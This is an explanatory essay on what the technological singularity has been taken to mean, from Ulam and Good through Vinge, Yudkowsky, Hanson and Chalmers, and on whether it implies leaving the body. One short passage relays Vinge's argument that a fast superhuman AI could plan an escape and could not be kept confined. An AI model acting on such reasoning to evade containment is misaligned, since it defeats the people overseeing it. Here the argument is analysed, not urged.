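# What the technological singularity is claimed to be, and whether it implies physical transcendence

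## Where the term came from and the main things it has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technology, usually artificial intelligence, changes human life so fast or so deeply that what comes afterwards no longer resembles what came before. Writers have used the name since the 1980s, and the image behind it goes back to the 1950s. Most versions are forecasts about computers, in which the cause is a machine, or a person joined to one, that thinks better than anyone now alive. A smaller literature treats the singularity as a forecast about economic growth. Some authors expect that people would leave their bodies as a result of the singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings of the term, none of which is that people leave their bodies.

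Some of the confusion comes from the word itself, which futurists borrowed from mathematics and physics.

### The borrowed word

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function has no finite value. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. As x shrinks towards zero, the value grows without limit, and at x = 0 the function has no value because division by zero is undefined.

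Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. When a heavy enough star collapses, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that its matter falls into a point of zero volume and infinite density, called the singularity. Around that point is the event horizon, the surface from inside which nothing can escape, not even light. The horizon has a finite size. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, its radius is about 3 kilometres, according to the astronomy text Lumen Learning's *24.5 Black Holes*. An astronaut could cross the horizon of a very massive black hole unharmed, but could not send a message back out. The infinitely dense centre may not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists take the prediction as a sign that general relativity breaks down there, while others hope it points to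 new physics.

The technological term draws on both the centre of a black hole and its horizon. In the sense based on the centre, some quantity such as computing speed or economic output shoots up to infinity. The sense based on the horizon claims only that people on this side cannot see what lies on the other, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. The objection that nothing in nature grows to infinity therefore applies only to the first claim. Sandberg complains that readers assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The horizon comparison is loose too, because an outside observer never learns what happened inside a black hole, whereas people would cross the technological horizon just by going on living.

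### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. After a century it is a 31-digit number, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. An exponential curve also has no special moment at which it "takes off", because the apparent bend in the graph moves when the scale of the axis changes.

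In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks fast enough for the formula to become infinite at a finite date. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and first doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year, and so on. It reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and 16 after three and three-quarters. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of the fourth year. The formula 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years, gives all these values. It again has the same form as 1/x, with the time remaining in place of x.

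These waiting times come from a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes. In the model, artificial researchers run on the computers they are improving. Each time the computers double in speed, the researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long.

The difference between the two kinds of growth fits into one equation. Let A be the quantity and let its rate of growth be

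dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly growth feeds on size. With r = 1, a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast, and the result is exponential. With any r above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the solution runs to infinity at a finite date. In the four-year example r is 2, so a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast.

Shrinking doubling times are not enough by themselves to make a quantity infinite by a finite date. If successive doublings take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, ten doublings take about 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5. The total time increases without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes any exponential but never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasizes this intermediate case because economists' usual equation, given above, does not include it.

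Hardly anyone expects growth to actually become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that any researcher in the field does, and treats a predicted date of infinite growth as a warning that some neglected factor must take over before then. For example, several researchers found that the historical record of world population fitted a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but since about 1970 the real figures have fallen away from the curve. Sandberg includes "infinite progress" among his nine meanings but remarks that few if any people find it plausible. The one possible exception he offers is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory puts infinite information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. Even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books made the singularity famous, settled on a double exponential, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg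 reports that Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed too unlikely.

### From an obituary to a book title

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had worked on the design of early computers. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress and the changes it brought to daily life. Progress and change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

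That single sentence is weak support for the claims later writers have based on it. Ulam put the remark just before it in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one, so either man could have chosen the word "singularity". In a letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also described the first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected.

In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes as close as one likes to every possible value. The function 1/x, by contrast, simply runs to infinity near zero. Ulam enjoyed this sort of wordplay, and on the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events from ancient history as "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis. So the remark may have been a mathematician's figure of speech for a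 place where extrapolation fails, with no particular growth curve in mind.

Nothing in it concerns superhuman minds. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, noticed this and concluded that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress". Von Neumann's own writing supports this reading. His 1955 essay for the business magazine Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, argued that the industrial revolution had run into a limit in the first half of the century. The limit was on safety, not on technical progress as such. For some two hundred years industry had been able to spread over more territory and into larger political units. He saw a danger from ordinary machines because that room was running out on a planet of fixed size.

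The idea of machines cleverer than people developed separately. The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge applied the word to intelligent machines. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The essay that spread the term was a talk he gave ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he called the event a singularity because it would be a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". For him, "the superhumanity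 is the essence" of the event. Many later writers credit Vinge with coining the term, which is fair if they mean the name of a thesis about superhuman intelligence, though the image of a singularity had been in print since 1958.

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*, brought the word to a far larger public and changed its meaning again. Someone who saw only the cover could reasonably suppose that the main subject is the body.

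### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the term had so many meanings that they irritated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it himself. In a post for the institute he had founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted the discussion into three schools and separated each school's core claim from a stronger one that its advocates sometimes make.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
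|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and people who judge by their own past expect too little of it | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, and (with a question mark) Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
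| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; once technology improves intelligence, the two form a loop | The loop runs away and produces minds vastly beyond the human before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The strong claim about the event horizon rests on a comparison with chess. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, an onlooker would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The strong claim about the intelligence explosion rests on a comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or runs away depending on how many new fissions each fission causes. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including the first, and the process stops. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth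 round alone contains about 117 improvements. The argument does not require a mathematical singularity, since Yudkowsky expects the ascent to end at physical limits and does not claim that it must follow a smooth curve.

The core claims are compatible and support one another. If technology is accelerating, it will be able to improve on the human brain sooner. Better minds would then speed up technology further, and a world shaped by them would probably be stranger than one that only had better cars and screens.

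The strong claims conflict, and Yudkowsky shows why with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster extends that trend to 2099, and machines become smarter than people before then. On the strong version of accelerating change, the trend continues. The strong event horizon thesis rules out such a forecast, because once machines are smarter than people, the forecaster is guessing what a mind superior to her own will choose to build. On the strong intelligence explosion thesis, the trend reflects how fast human engineers think, so once the engineers run on transistors instead of neurons, progress should be much faster than the trend predicts.

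The other two strong claims also conflict, though his example does not show this. One is that a runaway will carry intelligence rapidly up towards the limits of physics, which is a prediction about the world after smarter-than-human minds. The other is that this world is absolutely unpredictable, in which case nobody could justify the prediction.

Vinge avoided part of the conflict by using trends to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, but not what would follow. Based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he declared the old models void beyond that point. His essay also shows that the schools are useful for classifying claims but work poorly for classifying people, since all three appear within a few pages. He opens with the acceleration of technical progress, goes on to "an exponential runaway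 beyond any hope of control", which is an intelligence explosion, and describes science-fiction writers facing "an opaque wall across the future".

Sandberg reached nearly the same three groups and traced the division back to 1998. He warned that writers often treat ideas that would probably occur together as though each implied the others. His six remaining meanings are more marginal or overlap with these. One of them, from an old FAQ of the Extropians, a techno-optimist movement, defines the singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition has no thesis, since it gives no premises and nothing follows from it. He was harsher about "Apocalyptism", his name for the impression people get from a blog post about a newspaper article that some nerds expect something enormous but unspecified to happen.

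The term still has no settled meaning. The glossary of LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, lists several meanings. According to the glossary, people on the forum mostly use the term for the intelligence explosion.

### The economy and the body

Yudkowsky's list omits the economic singularity, a lasting acceleration of growth far beyond any historical rate. The economist Robin Hanson is its best-known theorist. In one of his models, which Sandberg reviews, machines become cheap enough to replace human workers instead of assisting them, and the economy then doubles in months instead of years. This could happen even if the machines were no cleverer than people, because a factory can produce more of them on demand, while a human worker takes two decades to grow up. The claim therefore doesn't depend on the event horizon or the intelligence explosion, although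 either could accompany it.

The mathematical meaning of "singularity" can apply most literally when the term refers to fast growth. In a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, more people produce more ideas, better technology supports more people, and population goes to infinity at a finite date. Vinge, however, would not have counted fast growth alone as the singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

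The term became connected to the body indirectly, through the idea of transcendence. Vinge included closer links between people and computers among his routes to superhuman intelligence, and wrote that these would allow "our participation in a kind of transcendence". Kurzweil subtitled his book *The Singularity Is Near* "When Humans Transcend Biology". The idea also appears in science fiction, where SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes the usual expected outcome as "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism".

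Physical transcendence could mean any of three things. Bodily transcendence means that people replace or leave their biological bodies, for example through mind uploading, which is copying the information in a brain into a computer that then runs as that mind. Transformation of matter means that intelligence reorganises matter and energy on a planetary or cosmic scale, within physical law. Escape from physical law means that minds overcome limits such as the speed of light, or leave the physical universe.

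## Vinge's claim: superhuman intelligence and the limits of prediction

Vinge's definition of the singularity includes nothing about leaving the body, reshaping matter or escaping the laws of physics, but he discusses immortality, merging minds and God towards the end of his 1993 essay. Whether his version implies physical transcendence depends on whether those passages are essential to his argument.

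### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge listed four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

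Any one of these would be enough, and mind uploading is not among them. The first requires no change to humans. Closer links to computers and better biology would change people but leave them in living bodies.

Vinge called the enhancement of human minds Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was probably "a much easier road" than building an AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Many of his examples were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, or helping stroke patients with a brain link that carried only 100 bits per second.

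All the routes except the biological one depend on improvements in computer hardware, and Vinge used that trend to set his window of 2005 to 2030, which has about four years left. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years.

Vinge reports that participants at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed widely about how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants expected computers to match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

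If the gap was that large, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of more complex machines. People would probably see the result as a golden age, but "it would also be an end of progress". This is the "glut of technical riches" he expected if there were no superhuman minds. By the same reasoning, a technology that gave everyone a durable artificial body but left their minds unchanged would not count as a singularity either.

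### Fast minds and deep minds

The weaker of the two kinds of superhuman mind Vinge distinguished is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape while little more than five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge used the example to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman AI safely confined.

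Vinge wrote that strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed". He could not say exactly what it would be, but compared it with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether even "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce a single human insight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the symposium version of the essay, includes an aside that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. On this view, the difference lies in how a mind is organised, and extra time cannot make up for it. Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, although most speculation assumed the weak kind.

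In a message to an online discussion in September 1998, Vinge wrote that mind uploading "in its most conservative form" would give only weak superhumanity, as the computers running the copied minds became faster. The uploaded people would seem superhuman to outsiders, but they "would not become much greater within themselves". Even if they were immortal, what they could do with their immortality would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint".

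So either bodily transcendence or Vinge's singularity could happen without the other. People could all move into computers without producing a mind deeper than a human one, and a strongly superhuman mind could arise in a machine that had never been a person.

### The thesis Vinge defended in 1998

Robin Hanson organized the 1998 discussion because he thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the concept properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians' email list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Good was invited but did not comment.

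Vinge began his replies by reducing his thesis to two claims. The first is that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

He also denied, in three replies, that anything would become infinite. He liked the word "singularity" because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that in mathematics the word can mean a place where "some regularity property is lost". For example, the graph of a number's distance from zero is a V. At the point of the V, the value is finite, at 0, but the slope jumps from −1 to 1, so someone who had studied only the left side would extend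 the line in the wrong direction.

After stating the two claims in his September message, Vinge added that "the form of the post-human environment is not at all specified or restricted!" He enjoyed speculating about that environment, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he warned that his scenarios contradicted one another. He told the novelist David Brin that his singularity was "a limited notion" that, unfortunately, did not rule out the destruction of humanity. In 1993, he had already named physical extinction as a possible outcome.

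Vinge's two claims do not entail physical transcendence. Both would be true if superhuman machines killed everyone and went on making discoveries that no human could have followed, but no human would have transcended the body.

This frustrated Hanson, who had hoped for a concept definite enough to analyse. After Vinge's message, he concluded that Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhuman minds. That is a little unfair, since the second claim is also about how well people could understand the changes. But Hanson was right that the definition has little content, and anyone who wants a picture of the future from it has to add the details themselves.

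Peter McCluskey, another commentator, wanted to replace "singularity" with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the idea could teach people to expect change to follow an S-shaped curve, speeding up and later levelling off, instead of a straight line. But he thought the word's mathematical overtones encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden vertical jump. Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his term. He liked "the transcendence" because it avoided this, though he thought its greatest weakness was perhaps that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations.

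McCluskey proposed the new name to calm expectations, and the only advantage Vinge mentioned was that it did not suggest infinity. Neither of them said anything about bodies, so the exchange does not show that physical transcendence had been the real subject all along. Vinge's two claims are about transcending human intelligence. He was comfortable with the vocabulary, though, and refers to "the transcendent critters" elsewhere in his replies. If the new name had caught on, it would probably have made the misunderstanding about bodies worse.

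### Which parts belong to the definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in his comment that "the singularity" could refer to at least three things, which he called Verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence; and Unpredictability, a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell which were part of the definition. If technology accelerates enormously and superhuman AI arrives, but people can still predict a good deal, it is unclear whether no singularity has happened or whether one has and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past each other.

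The 1993 essay does not define the Singularity consistently. Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", then a few pages later applies the same phrase to "the intellectual runaway", which is closer to Verticality. In 1998 he told Bostrom that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence", which removes it from the definition. His two remaining claims are superintelligence, which he did not restrict to machines, and a weaker form of Unpredictability.

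Vinge's later wording suggests that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is more basic to the singularity than the limits of prediction. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) used "singularity" for the event in which people "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, then made a further claim about what lies beyond it. So if superhuman minds arrive and turn out to be fairly easy to follow, the singularity will have happened and Vinge will have been wrong about its consequences.

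Vinge bases his argument for Verticality on how quickly ideas can be tested. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. Humans can imagine the outcome instead, and so can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Computers can simulate outcomes even faster, and Vinge expected the resulting speed-up to look vertical to humans.

Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he raised two objections. First, progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers became far faster over the last century, but the rate of progress hardly rose. Hal Finney, a contributor to the list, answered that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to make a difference.

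Another difficulty is that the argument from simulation is mostly about speed, and by Vinge's own account speed alone produces only weak superhumanity. He would need a separate argument to show that a deeper kind of mind would make progress nearly vertical. But he treats Verticality as a side effect, so Hanson could be right without refuting Vinge's two claims.

### The goldfish and the flatworm

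Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison of people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people, because he did not think every creature is baffled by anything much cleverer than itself. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express and work out an enormous range of things, and narrow ones. In his view, a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly. People can, and they also know a good deal about minds in general from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals. Groups can also often solve problems that are too complicated for any individual. Hanson therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always has, rather than impossible to predict beyond a certain point.

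The argument works well against the idea that people would be permanently clueless, but it proves less about prediction. Someone in 1900 could have followed a patient explanation of the transistor but could not have foreseen it. Similarly, people might understand every discovery a superhuman mind explained to them and still have no idea what it would discover next.

Finney considered the comparison from the animal's side. Insects don't understand human society, but their behaviour fits the few facts about humans that matter to them. A butterfly successfully treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and lice and cockroaches thrive living with people. By analogy, people might predict some simple things about posthumans without grasping their thoughts. So the goldfish comparison, even if it is apt, doesn't establish that posthumans would be totally unpredictable.

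The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that prediction does not require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. Predicting means giving some futures a higher probability than others, and one way to do that is to work out what physics rules out. Under special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could carry messages into the past, which is a good reason to think that no technology will ever produce such a signal. Researchers can sometimes find these limits without new physics. In 1982 two groups used elementary facts about quantum mechanics, known since the 1920s, to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

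Nielsen's limits apply to a superhuman mind too, but they only show what it cannot do. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, and added that such forecasts are already hard for existing societies.

Vinge partly conceded to both Nielsen and Hanson. He recalled once saying, perhaps through one of his fictional characters, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state, provided they could objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach. He admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for the strong version of unknowability, only an intuition. The mild version, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than in the past, still seemed "very credible" to him.

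Vinge even described a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would base its decisions on the results of a vast number of unconscious processes. To itself and others, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson replied that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word. Hanson then objected instead to the timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge thought this was likely to happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

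In 2005 Vinge was still using the mild version of the claim, that the world beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", but two years later he returned to the stronger one. He described events after the singularity as "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and added that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. He made the comparison in a short definition at the start of a talk about futures without a singularity, and offered no new argument for it. It has the same weakness as the goldfish comparison, since flatworms cannot think abstractly either. When critics challenged him, Vinge defended the mild claim, which is the better supported of the two.

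### Immortality, merged minds and God

Vinge introduces immortality with two suppositions: "Suppose we could tailor the Singularity. Suppose we could attain our most extravagant hopes." He then asks what people would wish for, and answers that humans would become their own successors and that immortality would be achievable, or at least a life as long as the universe could be made to last. This passage follows his discussion of extinction and describes the best case he could think of. Nothing earlier in the essay depends on it.

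Even in the best case, Vinge had doubts about living forever. A mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. He repeated the point in 1998, telling the writer Damien Broderick that he could imagine living ten thousand years, but would have to become something much greater to live a million or a billion. This difficulty concerns the mind and would arise in any kind of body.

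Vinge's idea of copied and merged minds is harder to set aside. He asks what will happen when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and when self-awareness can grow or shrink to suit a problem, and he calls these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity". Taken literally, this makes a claim about the nature of future minds part of the definition of the Singularity.

Copying and merging are best understood as a consequence that Vinge expected from one kind of superhuman mind. He inferred them from a guess that strongly superhuman entities would "likely" be able to communicate at rates far above those of speech or writing. He left them out five years later, when he reduced his thesis to two claims. Software could also do both without any human having left a body, so they would amount to bodily transcendence only if human minds took part.

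With his 1998 replies, Vinge included a short piece he had written two years earlier, imagining a worldwide network in which large minds form to work on a hard problem and then break up into "smaller souls". He compared this to the way bacteria exchange genes, so that even the losers of a competition contribute to later solutions. The result, he wrote, might be "the transcendent nature dreamed of by many brands of philosopher". But he presented the piece as a scenario, and as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He also acknowledged that he suspected he had come to the subject hoping that reasoning about technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs".

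Vinge's remark about "a kind of transcendence" comes in a sentence about safety. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, because it "allows our participation". He decided he could not be sure, partly because enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite". If participation is an advantage of this route, other routes must be able to reach the singularity without human participation. The remark therefore implies that the singularity could happen without human transcendence, while people remained as they are.

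The same is true of the words "create (or become)" in the 2007 talk, which Vinge (2011) used again in a talk to librarians. Creating a superhuman mind is enough to bring about the singularity, and becoming one is only an alternative. Even people who became superhuman might do so with drugs, genes or implants, and keep their bodies.

Vinge ended the essay with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who uses "God" for any mind that has grown "beyond the scale of our comprehension". Dyson defines God by what people fail to understand and doesn't mention power over matter, so the line restates Vinge's second claim in grander terms rather than predicting omnipotence. In the symposium version, Vinge also imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods" who serve human wishes, and adds that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. He left that passage out of the version printed in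 *Whole Earth Review* later that year.

Vinge was most cautious about escape from physical law. When Benford insisted that even superhumans would have to obey the laws of the universe, Vinge replied that some apparent barriers might be misconceptions. But he told Damien Sullivan, another commentator, that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers. He thought the speculation that they might find a way of "leaking out" belonged to "a different category of progress" from the one his thesis described. Such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him, though, partly because he had been reading Greg Egan's science fiction.

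### What strict unpredictability would forbid

Some of Vinge's readers held the strong version of the unknowability claim more firmly than he did. In a post titled *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) quotes Dan Clemmensen, who thought it impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might choose to do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson replied that this claim, taken literally, seemed clearly false.

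If Clemmensen were right that no probability can be assigned to what happens once a superintelligence exists, nobody could say that the singularity will lead people to leave their bodies. That would mean assigning bodily transcendence a probability close to 1, which this strict view rules out, as it does a probability close to 0. Likewise, a forecast that a superintelligence will rebuild the solar system would be no better than a forecast that it will leave matter as it is.

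Clemmensen makes an exception for what physics settles, as does Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability, so the strict view permits some firm forecasts. Those about transcendence are negative. For example, if known physics is correct, superhuman minds will not send signals faster than light. A strict believer in unpredictability therefore has more reason to deny escape from physical law, the most extravagant kind of transcendence, than any other kind.

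The contributors who made bold forecasts either rejected the strict view or contradicted it. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a spherical wave at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which is a clear case of the transformation of matter. His forecast was consistent with his view that Unpredictability was probably false. He also noted that if it were true, trying to steer the singularity towards a good outcome would be pointless. Yudkowsky declared that human bodies and human society would not survive the singularity, but in the same comment he dismissed the question of what life would be like afterwards as having no proper answer. If that question had no answer, he had no grounds for saying that human bodies would be gone.

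If Vinge's milder claim is right, such forecasts are possible but less reliable than forecasts about ordinary technology. Someone who predicts that people will upload themselves after the singularity still has to show that copying a working brain is possible and that people, or whatever minds are then in charge, would choose to do it.

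## The intelligence explosion as a claim about minds and software

Vinge's thesis requires only that people create a superhuman mind or become one. In his argument for an intelligence explosion, published 28 years before Vinge's essay, Good explained how the first such mind could lead to far greater ones.

### Good's argument step by step

Good's reasoning fits into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
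2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Later writers often end the quotation before the condition in step 5, but a book excerpt on the reading site Bookmate includes it.

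Steps 1 and 2 are about the machine's abilities, regardless of what it is made of. Step 3 is about design, which is information, and Good's argument leaves open who would build the better machine or how long that would take. This hardly matters for a computer program, which is nearly finished once it is designed, but a new chip also needs a factory. Step 4 mentions people only as less capable than the machines. In step 5, Good pictures people still alive, with nothing left that they need to invent, and at some risk of losing control of the machines.

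The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* mentions the "physical embodiment" of memory and meaning. Good thought the machine, like a brain, would need some physical way of holding both. He also wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was hoping that the species would survive, which is different from hoping that people would leave their bodies.

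The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. A machine that could design a better one might never do so, and a long series of shrinking improvements might produce only a small total gain.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in a form that deals with both problems. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises and conclusion are:

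1. Before long, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI++.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, both of which Chalmers considered conservative. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It could be a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent the work. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost trivially true. If AI+ systems tried hard to build something better but lacked the ability, the argument would be wrong, because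 no defeater would have stopped them.

Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect AI. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both reasons assume that brains work mechanically, but neither requires any particular person to move into a computer. Chalmers also measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

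The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because researchers who have trained a human-level system could then improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Brain emulation, the technique behind mind uploading, may well not be, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Uploading would therefore not be enough to reach AI+, although Chalmers thought that fast or numerous copies might help researchers find an extendible method.

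The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. If each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

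Suppose AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer. Then 49 generations are enough. But he also considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that series, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

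Such percentages require a scale of intelligence. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts the argument to scales that roughly match people's intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent.

### When a loop runs away

In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, the outcome depends on r, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If r is 0.8, the first improvement leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, then 0.512, and the total number of improvements, including the first, approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If r is 0.95, the total approaches 20. If r is 1.05, the total passes 220 after fifty rounds, and if r is 1.2, it passes 54,000.

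So a forecaster who can measure r only to within 10%, and gets a result of 1, cannot tell a process that ends after ten improvements from one that never ends. The value of r might also start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out. The arithmetic also leaves out how long each round takes. If each round took a decade, even an r of 1.2 would not look much like an explosion to the people living through it.

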